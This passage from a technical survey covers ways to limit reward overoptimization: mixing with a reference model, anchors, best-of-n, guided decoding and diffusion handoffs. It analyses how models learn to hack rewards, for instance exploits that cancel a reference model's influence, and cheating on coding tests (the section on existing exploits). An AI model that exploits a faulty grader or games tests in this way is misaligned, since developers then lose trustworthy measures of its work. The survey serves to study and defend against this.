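At $\lambda = 0.5$, this is $2h^* - h_{\text{ref}}$. Suppose the reference model would start an exploit one time in a million. For the mixture to start it half the time, the trainable model must give it a probability of 999,999 in a million, which is an ordinary level of confidence for a language model. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the trainable model would need log-odds of about 124, far outside the usual range. A small $\lambda$ therefore makes it hard in practice for the trainable model to cancel the reference model's influence, but it makes learning rare useful behavior just as hard.

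Gan and Zhu warn that the trainable logits can grow until they overwhelm the frozen ones, and they suspect this is why LAPO reached similar accuracy with fixed and adaptive weights. After each training step, the adaptive version tests both the trainable half and the mixture on 100 held-out problems. It raises the reference model's weight if the mixture solves more of them and lowers it if the trainable half does. As a safeguard, the reference model gets all the weight if it is more accurate than the trainable half and this comparison gives no clear reason to change the weight.

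This safeguard would miss most reward hacking, because it measures accuracy with the same kind of reward as training. A trainable model that has learned an exploit would pass more of the held-out problems than the mixture, and the algorithm would respond by reducing the reference model's share. With Gan and Zhu's settings, a lead of 60 problems out of 100 would reduce that share to 8%. To work as a defense, the safeguard would need a separate estimate of the true reward.

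There are more direct ways to prevent cancellation:

- A KL penalty on the mixture charges for the combined behavior, however the trainable half produces it, but this brings back the ordinary KL frontier.
- A cap on the trainable half's log-odds sets a firm limit. With a cap of 10 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the one-in-a-million exploit could reach a probability of at most 13% in the mixture.
- Mixing only after training, as DeRa does, gives the optimized model no opportunity to compensate.

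Averaging probabilities instead of logits also prevents the trainable model from fully cancelling the reference model's influence, because every token keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ times its reference probability. At $\lambda = 0.5$, an exploit that requires 20 tokens in a row that the reference model would almost never write has a probability of at most about one in a million. But real exploits rarely require so many unlikely tokens, because the reference model is often likely to finish a command once the first few tokens are in place.

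### Reference samples as anchors

*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses averaged probabilities only in the training update, so the finished model runs alone. The method trains a model with RL until accuracy on held-out math problems starts to fall, then returns to the best checkpoint and uses a frozen copy of it to guide further training. This frozen copy is therefore not a reference model in the usual sense. The reward in both training and testing is whether the final answer is correct, so the decline in accuracy is a failure to generalize to new problems rather than exploitation of a faulty grader.

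They first tried a KL penalty toward the best checkpoint. Weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a weight of 1.0 prevented it but also stopped further improvement. They argue that the penalty penalizes a model for answers that are unlikely under the frozen model, but only slightly for losing some of the frozen model's good solutions. A model can therefore settle on a few familiar shortcuts with little penalty.

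ARMOR puts those solutions back into the training data. For each problem, the trainable model writes 15 answers and the frozen model contributes one correct answer, called an anchor. This adds about 25% overhead to generating answers. The update then treats all 16 as if they came from a weighted average of the two models, with 87.5% or 93.75% of the weight on the trainable one. The current trainable model periodically replaces the frozen one.

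The table compares the best checkpoint from ordinary RL with the best one after ARMOR. AIME and AMC are math competitions.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL | 37.1% | 15.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL then ARMOR | 43.0% | 18.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, RL | 37.0% | 28.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, RL then ARMOR | 48.1% | 34.5% | 80.4% |

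The comparison is strong because the baseline already benefits from early stopping. The team used AIME 2024 to choose the checkpoints, which inflates the scores on that benchmark, but scores on the other two also improved. With a different RL algorithm, the gains were smaller and scores on general knowledge fell slightly.

The anchors prevented the decline. When Huang and colleagues kept the averaging but removed the anchors, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed with each of three mixing weights. With anchors but no averaging, training stayed stable but accuracy peaked lower. The averaging mainly loosens a limit on how far each update can change the model. Suppose a token's probability has fallen to 0.1% in the trainable model but is still 50% in the frozen one. The ordinary limit would let an update raise it to about 0.13%, while the averaged version allows about 1%. The averaging therefore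 lets the model quickly relearn what it has forgotten, but does nothing to stop it from learning an exploit.

Anchors would offer limited protection against a faulty grader. The algorithm skips any problem on which all the trainable model's own answers earn the same reward, so a model that always uses a successful exploit would never receive an anchor. And an anchor only has to earn full reward, so it could be an exploit if the frozen checkpoint had already learned one. Generating anchors with a model from before RL would reduce that risk. Huang and colleagues didn't test such anchors, but they report that a KL penalty toward the base model made performance fall quickly.

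### Moving further from the reference model

When $\lambda$ is above 1, the reference model's weight is negative, so the mixture exaggerates whatever training changed instead of reducing it. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025) choose the token with the highest ratio $\pi_{\text{opt}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at each step, which is what DeRa would choose as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. They note that doing this without restriction typically produces degenerate text, so they consider only tokens whose probability under the optimized model is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's.

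With that filter, the method got a higher average score from a separate reward model than ordinary decoding or best-of-2 across six datasets and four models trained with DPO. On one dataset, a Llama model's score rose from 0.68 to 2.21. These optimized models probably still had room to improve on the reward, like the Reddit summarizer that did better with a lighter penalty. The results don't include a model that was already overoptimized.

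For such a model, a $\lambda$ above 1 can make exploits much more frequent. Suppose the reference model starts an exploit in one of every million answers, and training has raised this to 1% of answers. The mixture starts the exploit in about one of every 10,000 answers at $\lambda = 0.5$, and in 99% of answers at $\lambda = 2$. The filter used by Berdoz and colleagues would block this exploit only if its first token fell below the cutoff.

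Experiments with DeRa and DeRaDiff show milder versions of this problem. Liu and colleagues trained a model to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding claims. At $\lambda = 2$ it added fewer claims, but at $\lambda = 5$ it copied the arguments word for word and inserted nonsense. For images, the SDXL model trained at a weight of 2,000 gave a PickScore of 0.2243 at $\lambda = 4$, lower than the 0.2273 of the reward-hacked model it was supposed to imitate. Manujith and colleagues partly blame the mixed variance, which can become invalid when $\lambda$ is above 1, but the more likely cause is that the mean moves beyond what either model predicts. The mixed variance can't become invalid when both models have the same variance, as theirs do.

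## Letting the reference model write while a reward score steers it

Averaging and mixing both start from a model trained to increase reward. A developer can also skip that training, have the reference model write everything, and use a reward model's scores to choose among its answers or steer it as it writes. Each answer then takes more compute to generate.

### Best-of-n and soft best-of-n

Best-of-n returns whichever of $n$ independent answers from the reference model has the highest proxy reward.

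To find the KL divergence from the reference model, replace each answer's proxy reward with its percentile $u$ among the reference model's answers. The percentile of a single answer is uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1} \log\left(nu^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

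The formula gives 1.84 nats for $n = 16$ and 3.17 nats for $n = 64$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound. The true divergence is lower when the reference model often repeats the same answers. For example, if the model has only two possible answers and gives each half the time, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

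Best-of-$n$ also can't return any answer more than $n$ times as often as the reference model writes it, which is a stricter limit than its KL divergence alone implies. If one in a million of the reference model's answers uses some exploit, at most 64 in a million of best-of-64's answers use it. Another model with the same KL divergence from the reference model, 3.17 nats, could use it in 27% of its answers.

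Soft best-of-n also starts with $n$ scored answers, but chooses among them at random, returning answer $i$ with probability:

$$\frac{\exp(r_i/\beta)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\beta)}$$

With a very large $\beta$, the method is nearly the same as sampling from the reference model, and with a very small $\beta$ it is nearly the same as ordinary best-of-n. As $n$ grows with $\beta$ fixed, the output distribution approaches the one that maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$.

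### Why selection still overoptimizes

The highest of many noisy scores is probably an overestimate. If 64 answers are equally good and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score, the highest score is about 2.3 standard deviations too high on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

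Overestimation alone doesn't make the true reward fall. In this example, the true reward stays flat. If the answers also varied in quality, it would rise, though more slowly than the proxy. It falls only if the highest-scoring answers are worse on average than those that score slightly lower.

This happens in practice, as in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B as the reference model and increased $n$ to 512. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. On the harder reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

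Khalaf and colleagues analyzed when such a peak occurs. Let $r_{\text{true}}(u)$ be the average true reward of answers at proxy percentile $u$. The average true reward of best-of-n is:

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r_{\text{true}}(u)\; nu^{n-1}\, du$$

They conclude that as $n$ grows, $f$ either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The true reward can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

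Their theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th proxy percentiles and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Then $f$ is 0.61 at $n = 3$, 0.05 at $n = 40$ and 0.63 at $n = 1{,}000$, so it changes direction twice. With best-of-n, $f$ has at most one peak if $r_{\text{true}}$ rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. That is plausible for a reward model that judges ordinary answers well and extreme ones badly, but checking it requires measuring the true reward.

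### Choosing how hard to select

HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to look for the setting at which average true reward peaks. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, then solves for that setting. For soft best-of-n, the peak occurs when proxy percentile and true reward are uncorrelated among the answers it returns. With weaker selection, returned answers with higher proxy scores still tend to have higher true reward, so selecting harder helps.

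Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and uses the result as $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling. The developer therefore has a single setting, $\mu$, that can vary continuously. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, the method's KL divergence from the reference model is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward. It therefore closely approximates a KL-penalized optimum without any training, and it will overoptimize in the same way if $\mu$ is too high.

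In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top-scoring answers. Even when the proxy was wrong for just 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\beta$ had about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50. They also trained small proxy reward models on a gold model's preferences, with a fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B as the reference model. In the runs that overoptimized, tuning $\beta$ avoided the decline in the gold model's score. In runs where the proxy always disagreed with the gold model, it was best to ignore the proxy and use the reference model alone.

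Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied what best-of-n can guarantee. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical error on the reference model's answers. Let $C$ measure how poorly the reference model covers the answers of some better model. It is the average, over the better model's answers, of how many times likelier that model is to give them. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall in true reward compared with the better model is at most about:

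$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

Drawing more candidates shrinks the first term because a good answer is more likely to be among them, but it also raises the chance that the reward model makes a large mistake. The bound is lowest when $n$ is around $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, but a developer usually knows neither $C$ nor $\varepsilon$.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, applies the chi-squared penalty at generation time. It draws $n$ answers and gives each a weight of $\max(0, (r - \tau)/\beta)$, with the threshold $\tau$ set so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Because $\beta$ controls how strongly the method favors high-reward answers, independently of $n$, the guarantee doesn't get worse as $n$ increases. The weights grow linearly with reward instead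 of exponentially, so the method needs far fewer candidates than it would with a KL penalty. With the best $\beta$, the shortfall is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, and Huang and colleagues proved that no method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee much better.

In experiments with Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 candidates, best-of-n with a weak reward model lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With a much larger reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences on other tasks were not statistically significant. The setup also favors pessimism, because it used its best $\beta$ while best-of-n used a fixed, very large $n$.

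Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ mostly matched or beat pessimism in those experiments, or needed fewer samples. They also prove that best-of-n is close to optimal when the goal is to win comparisons against the reference model's answers. To keep extra candidates from causing harm, they propose returning a random answer from the top $1/M$ of candidates. With $M = 64$ and 6,400 candidates, the answer is drawn from the top 100. The developer still has to choose $M$, which is much the same decision as choosing $n$.

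Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtract a penalty from an answer's score when the prediction is poor. At $n = 512$, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. But ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 80.3% and 22.1%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from typical answers being correct more often on these tasks. That may not hold on tasks where good answers are unusual.

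### Weighting the reference model and the reward

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add a weight for the reference model's own confidence. With one reward model, their method, SLOP, aims for the distribution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{w_1} \exp\left(w_2\, r(x,y)\right)$$

Setting $w_1$ above 1 favors answers that are likely under the reference model, and a negative $w_2$ favors answers to which the reward model gives low scores. HedgeTune for soft best-of-n is essentially the case where $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2$ can't be negative. SLOP can also include more reward models or language models, each with its own weight.

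The reference model writes $n$ candidates, and the software chooses one with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{w_1-1}\exp(w_2 r)$. The exponent is $w_1 - 1$ because sampling from the reference model already contributes one factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Gradient ascent sets the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ to maximize the average true reward of the chosen answers on a calibration set of prompts with known true rewards.

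Wang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions with pictures, using an artificial reward model that favored a wrong answer at a chosen rate. The reference model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, was right 63.4% of the time. As the reward model got less accurate, calibration reduced its weight, and accuracy fell only to about the reference model's level. When the reward model was right less than 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, calibration made its weight negative and accuracy rose again. This shows that calibration can detect a reward model that is often wrong, which is easier than detecting one that is wrong only about rare exploits.

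In the GSM8K experiment, one of four small language models generated up to 200 candidates per problem. SLOP scored each candidate using the probabilities all four models assigned to it, rather than a learned reward model. Calibration used 200 problems and testing used the other 1,119. The table gives average accuracy for values of $n$ from 20 to 200. The last column gives the accuracy from always returning the candidate with the highest weighted score.

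| Reference model | Alone | Most accurate best-of-n | SLOP, random choice | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

The best-of-n baseline is strong because it is the most accurate of five versions, each using a different score. SLOP improved on it by up to 3.4 points for the three weaker reference models but not for Phi-3.5-mini. For the two weakest, calibration gave by far the largest weight to Phi-3.5-mini, so most of the improvement over the reference model probably comes from using a stronger model as judge.

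### Guiding each token

Selection among finished answers wastes most of what the reference model writes. Guided decoding applies the reward while the answer is still in progress. At each position, the reference model proposes its $k$ most likely next tokens, and the reward model scores the text so far with each of them appended. The software then gives each candidate token $v$ the score:

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y_{<t}v)$$

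It either picks the token with the highest score or draws one with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, then moves to the next position.

Guided decoding relies on scores for partial answers, but reward models normally learn from comparisons of complete ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that this training leaves the scores of partial answers undetermined, because changing them has no effect on the training loss. A reward model could score complete answers perfectly and still give every unfinished answer a zero, in which case guided decoding would do nothing until the last token. Real reward models give partial answers varying scores, but these may reflect irrelevant features, such as a missing conclusion.

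One remedy is to train the reward model on partial answers too, labeling the opening of a preferred answer as better than the opening of the rejected one. On Reddit summaries, this raised the average reward from 1.57 to 2.36, close to the 2.41 from PPO training and the 2.2 from best-of-n. On a dialogue task, it reached only −0.88, compared with 0.17 for best-of-n. These are averages of reward-model scores over 100 samples, so they don't show whether the text was better.

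The label can also be wrong for the opening, since a good start can lead to a bad answer. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability and another always leads to 4. Averaging over the reference model's continuations favors the second opening, even though only the first can lead to the best answer. The paper argues that an opening should get the score of its best continuation.

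For a KL-penalized optimum, however, the right score is $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[\exp(r/\beta)]$, where the average is over the reference model's continuations. The first opening then scores 5.3 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.7 at $\beta = 10$, so which opening is better depends on the penalty. Scoring by the best continuation corresponds to having no penalty, which makes it the most vulnerable to overestimated rewards. The team's model is faster, though, because it scores every possible next token at once. This cut the time to generate a summary from 19.4 seconds to 3.0.

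Guided decoding can also overoptimize. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), stronger guidance with ARGS, a method that uses an ordinary reward model, raised the average reward, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the comparison answers fell below 40%. A tight cap on the reward for each token prevented this. Best-of-$n$ can make an answer at most $n$ times likelier, but guided decoding has no such limit because small changes at each token multiply over a long answer.

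### Guiding a diffusion model

In reward-guided diffusion, each denoising step also moves the noisy image in a direction that should raise the reward of the finished image. The exact direction is the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp(g\,r(x_{\text{final}}))]$, where $g = 1/\beta$ is the guidance strength and the average is over all the finished images the current noisy image could become. Computing this average is infeasible, so most implementations predict only a few finished images, often just one.

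*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) showed that this shortcut makes the guidance too strong. With a single predicted image, the logarithm and exponential cancel, so the guidance follows that image's reward as if the outcome were already certain. The paper works through a case in which finished images follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ and the reward is minus the squared distance to a target. At $g\sigma^2 = 1$, exact guidance would move the average image 67% of the way to the target and keep 33% of the variance, while the shortcut moves it 108% of the way and keeps 14%.

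Predicting more images barely helps, because the result changes by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log k}$ when the number of predictions rises from one to $k$. Dandapanthula and Boffi instead propose *reward damping*, which weakens the guidance while the outcome is uncertain:

$$g_t = \frac{g}{1 + 2g\,v_t}$$

Here $v_t$ is the variance of the finished image given the current noisy one. In the example above, guidance starts at a third of its full strength and reaches full strength at the last step. This exactly corrects the error for normal distributions with the same variance in every direction. For real images, $\sigma$ is unknown and becomes another setting to tune.

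Damping was tested on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. With a reward for blueness, ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while damping kept the fur orange and made the sweater and background blue. With a reward for brightness in one part of the picture, ordinary guidance removed a welder from the scene, while damping kept him. Damping did at least as well as using eight predicted images per step, with an eighth of the compute per step. The evidence is mostly individual pictures rather than scores on a held-out reward over many prompts, so it's unclear how often damping helps.

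Damping also can't move an image from one distant type of result to another. If half of all starting noise leads to pictures with the requested sign, guidance may improve each picture without changing whether it has the sign. Best-of-n can find a picture with the sign by trying different starting noise. In an idealized version of this case, it succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, or 94% for four images.

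Damping brings the images closer to what exact guidance would produce, but exact guidance still optimizes the proxy reward, so it would turn the fox blue if the reward for blueness were strong enough.

### Existing exploits, calibration and ability

Selection can amplify any exploit that the reference model already produces, and the danger is greatest on problems the model rarely solves honestly. Suppose the model can never solve a coding problem honestly, but it cheats in 0.6% of attempts, the rate Thaman found for DeepSeek-V3, and cheating passes the tests. Best-of-16 would return an exploit 9% of the time, and best-of-64 would return one 32% of the time. If the model also solved the problem honestly in 30% of attempts, and the software chose at random among passing answers, only about 2% of the passing answers that best-of-$n$ returned would be exploits, however large $n$ was.

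This also makes calibration risky. If the calibration prompts resemble those in actual use, an exploit too rare to appear in calibration will also be fairly rare among the selected answers. But a developer who calibrates on easy problems and uses the same $n$ on hard ones could get many more exploits than expected. And if the "true" rewards in calibration come from another model, HedgeTune and SLOP will tune their settings to that model's mistakes.

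Like the chi-squared penalty, this method limits rare skills as well as rare exploits. If the reference model writes a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-64 finds one at most 0.64% of the time, even with a perfect reward model and 64 times the generation compute. The same limit appears on GSM8K, where Gemma-3-1B reached only 62.8% with Phi-3.5-mini helping to choose among its answers, while Phi-3.5-mini reached 81.5% answering alone.

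## Switching models partway through image generation

A mixture with a fixed $\lambda$ gives the reference model the same share of every denoising step. Early steps determine the composition, such as the subject's pose and position, and late steps fill in texture and small details. A developer who hands only some steps to the reference model is therefore choosing which features of the picture that model controls.

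### Why composition comes first

In *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, Beyler and Bach (2026) use spatial scale to explain the order in which features appear. In photographs, coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones, while random noise is equally strong at every scale. Adding noise to a photograph therefore hides its fine detail first and its outlines last. Generation runs in the opposite direction, so the outlines appear first. Whether the final image has a given feature is settled during a particular window of steps. Before that window, the image could still turn out either way, and after it the outcome is nearly certain.

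For example, suppose a finished image is a single number, either +1 or −1 with equal probability. A noisy version is $\sqrt{a}$ times that number plus $\sqrt{1-a}$ times standard Gaussian noise. From an average noisy version of +1, the odds of finishing at +1 are $e^{2a/(1-a)}$ to 1. That is a probability of 50.5% at $a = 0.01$, 88% at $a = 0.5$, and almost exactly 100% at $a = 0.9$. Jena and colleagues ran a similar simulation with two clusters of values. Denoising from a very noisy sample could reach either cluster, while a nearly clean sample stayed in its cluster.

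### What each order should change

Let $x_t$ be the noisy image at the switch point, and suppose the optimized model has reached the KL-penalized optimum with weight $\beta$. It produces noisy images with probability

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(x_t) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\exp(r/\beta) \mid x_t\right]$$

and finishes each of them with probability

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(x_0 \mid x_t) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid x_t)\, \exp(r(x_0)/\beta)$$

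A reference-first handoff replaces the first distribution with the reference model's, and an optimized-first handoff replaces the second. Suppose half of the reference model's images have a centered subject and, independently, 10% have an over-smooth texture. A centered subject earns $2\beta$ more reward and a smooth texture $3\beta$ more. If the composition settles before the switch and the texture after it, the results are:

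| Generation | Centered subject | Over-smooth texture |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 10% |
| Optimized model | 88% | 69% |
| Reference-first handoff | 50% | 69% |
| Optimized-first handoff | 88% | 10% |

In this example, starting with the reference model restores varied compositions but leaves the hacked texture, while starting with the optimized model removes the texture but doesn't restore the variety. Real features don't separate so neatly, and real training may end far from the optimum, so this prediction needs to be checked against experiments.

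### Reference first, with a hard switch

*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) tested the reference-first order with the pretrained generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and SDXL as reference models. It trained each with ReFL, which generates a whole image but passes the reward's gradient through only one step near the end. As the training reward rose, faces began to look alike and the same spots of light appeared in the backgrounds.

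Their handoff counts steps down from $T = 40$ and switches models at step $T'$. Writing $\epsilon$ for the noise that a model predicts, the rule is:

$$\epsilon(x_t) = \begin{cases} \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t) & \text{if } t > T' \\ \epsilon_{\text{opt}}(x_t) & \text{if } t \le T' \end{cases}$$

At $T' = 30$, the reference model runs the first 10 steps and the optimized model runs the other 30. With SD1.5, this gave noticeably more varied images without a visible loss of quality. Sorokin and colleagues then tried nine switch points, from $T' = 37$ down to $T' = 5$. Giving the optimized model more steps generally raised quality and lowered diversity.

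Trying another switch point takes no retraining, and only one model runs at each step. The method requires storing two sets of weights, but a developer who trained a LoRA adapter could avoid most of the extra storage by turning the adapter on at the switch point.

An ordinary ReFL model needed at least 30 of the 40 steps to produce high-quality images. Sorokin and colleagues suggest this is because the optimized model generates the whole image during training. It can then raise the reward by changing the early steps, which leaves less for the late steps to do. The early steps can change even though the gradient passes only through a late step, because one network handles every step. Beyler and Bach likewise note that the network's behavior at early steps can still change when a method leaves those steps out of the training loss.

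ImageReFL trains the model for the handoff. It adds noise to a real photograph up to an intermediate step, has the model denoise it from there, and adjusts the model to raise the reward of the result. The model therefore has to improve an image whose composition comes from the photograph. The training also includes an ordinary denoising loss, and every fourth update is a normal ReFL update. With 10 optimized steps, a model trained this way matched or beat ordinary ReFL with 30.

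The table gives two scores for each setup, ImageReward and then diversity, which is the average distance between images made from the same prompt. None of the models was trained on ImageReward. The ReFL handoff used 30 optimized steps for SD1.5 and 20 for SDXL, and the ImageReFL handoff used 10 and 5.

| Generation | SD1.5, trained on HPSv2.1 | SD1.5, trained on PickScore | SDXL, trained on HPSv2.1 | SDXL, trained on PickScore |
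|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL for all steps | 1.163 / 0.172 | 0.877 / 0.179 | 1.475 / 0.153 | 1.382 / 0.122 |
| Reference model, then ReFL | 1.070 / 0.220 | 0.850 / 0.219 | 1.445 / 0.232 | 1.357 / 0.217 |
| Reference model, then ImageReFL | 1.178 / 0.220 | 0.960 / 0.217 | 1.519 / 0.212 | 1.423 / 0.209 |

With the ordinary ReFL model, the handoff raised diversity by 22% to 77%, but ImageReward, a held-out preference score, fell slightly in all four setups. The match between image and prompt, measured by CLIPScore, improved in all four. The table compares only finished models, so it doesn't show whether stopping ReFL training earlier would have done as well.

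The ImageReFL model scored higher than ReFL on ImageReward in all four setups, though the difference in the first setup is within the margin of error. This is better evidence of a real improvement, but the real photographs and the extra loss may account for part of it. In a study with 20 people and 4,800 votes, ImageReFL's win rate over ReFL was 69% to 77% for diversity. For attractiveness, it was 69% to 73% in three setups and 46% in the other, SD1.5 trained on HPSv2.1.

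### Reference first, with a gradual handoff

Annealed importance guidance (AIG), the method that Jena and colleagues preferred to LoRA scaling, changes over gradually. At each step it combines the two models' distributions over noisy images in a geometric mixture:

$$p_{\text{AIG}}(x_t, t) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t)^{\gamma(t)}\; p_{\text{opt}}(x_t, t)^{1-\gamma(t)}$$

As in DeRaDiff, this comes down to a weighted average of the two models' predictions, but here the reference model's weight changes during denoising. It starts at 1 and falls to 0 by the end, following:

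$$\gamma(t) = 1 - \left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^p$$

At $p = 1$ the changeover is linear. At $p = 2$ the optimized model has only a quarter of the weight halfway through, and it gets more than half only in the last 29% of the schedule. Its average weight over all steps is $1/(p+1)$. Dropping $\gamma$ from 1 to 0 at a single step would give the hard switch in ImageReFL, which Jena and colleagues mention but leave for future work.

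They trained two pretrained models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, separately on PickScore and HPSv2, which gave four setups. They compared AIG at seven values of $p$ with a range of LoRA scales and with KL penalties at eight weights from 0.1 to 50. To measure diversity, they generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts and compared them with the reference model's images from the same seeds.

For both models trained on PickScore, AIG had the best tradeoff between reward and diversity. LoRA scaling was competitive on FID but lost more of the reference model's range of images. With HPSv2, AIG's lead was smaller. LoRA scaling tended to beat the KL penalty with PickScore but lose to it with HPSv2. The best KL penalty weight also depended on the model: SDXL produced good images at a weight of 10, while the smaller model broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1.

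These comparisons used the training reward, so AIG's lead could come from exploiting that reward. CLIP scores are more useful because they weren't used in training. All the optimized models tended to score below their reference models on CLIP, and AIG scored higher than LoRA scaling on most sets of prompts.

In the user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes. Each screen showed nine AIG images beside nine from the optimized model alone, all for the same prompt. People preferred AIG for both diversity and quality, and it followed prompts no worse. The optimized model had no regularization, so the study shows that AIG is better than leaving a hacked model alone. It did not test whether people would prefer AIG to a KL penalty, LoRA scaling or an earlier checkpoint.

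AIG also assumes that a high-reward picture exists close to the composition the reference model has started. Jena and colleagues expect this to be true for style but often false for the number or placement of objects. If a prompt specifies four roses and the early steps lay out three, the optimized model may take over too late to add one. Consistent with this, AIG did little to improve prompt-following.

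Sorokin and colleagues compared AIG with their hard switch, using the same ReFL models for both. The hard switch scored 0.05 to 0.24 higher on ImageReward in the four setups, at similar diversity. It also runs one model per step instead of two. They tried only one AIG setting, so AIG might have scored as well with a different changeover schedule.

### Optimized first: injection sampling

In the optimized-first order, the optimized model starts the image, and generation then returns to the reference model. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) used this order in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* and called it *injection sampling*. Their reference model was a pretrained generator of celebrity faces. They used DDPO to train three optimized models, one for aesthetic score, one for small JPEG files and one for large JPEG files.

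They generated 15 images with each optimized model. Then they generated them again from the same seeds, switching to the reference model after 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 of the 40 steps, and measured cosine distances between the predicted clean images. Most of the difference between the two models' final images came from the early steps, and the picture changed little even when the reference model took over halfway.

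This fits the prediction that an optimized-first handoff doesn't restore varied compositions, at least when the switch happens midway. It is weaker evidence about texture, because cosine distance between whole images probably reflects large areas of light and color much more than fine detail. The reference model could have repaired the skin texture in every face and barely changed the measurement. Barceló and colleagues were studying where training had its effect, and they did not report the reward, diversity or visible artifacts of the images after the switch.

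### Late steps and damaged texture

If late steps mostly control texture, an optimized model that runs only those steps could still do a lot of damage. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, found that training on late steps produced the most hacking. Methods such as ReFL concentrate on late steps partly because a prediction of the finished image from an early step is too poor to score. Shen and colleagues' method, Direct-Align, avoids this by adding known noise $\epsilon$ to a clean image $x_0$:

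$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

Here $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the amounts of image and noise. The model predicts only a small part of the noise, and the software subtracts the rest exactly. The recovered image is then clear enough for the reward model to score, even at a very noisy step.

Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore in three ways: on the noisiest quarter of the schedule, on all of it, and on the cleanest quarter. For each of 200 prompts, annotators saw one image from each model. If any looked too saturated, too smooth or short of detail, they marked the worst as hacked. Training only on the cleanest quarter led to a significantly higher hacking rate, and training on the whole schedule also led to a considerable rate. Shen and colleagues attribute this to PickScore's tendency to score smooth images higher.

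The annotators judged texture and color within single images, so a model that gave every portrait the same pose could have passed this test. The result is therefore compatible with ImageReFL, where restricting the optimized model to late steps preserved diversity.

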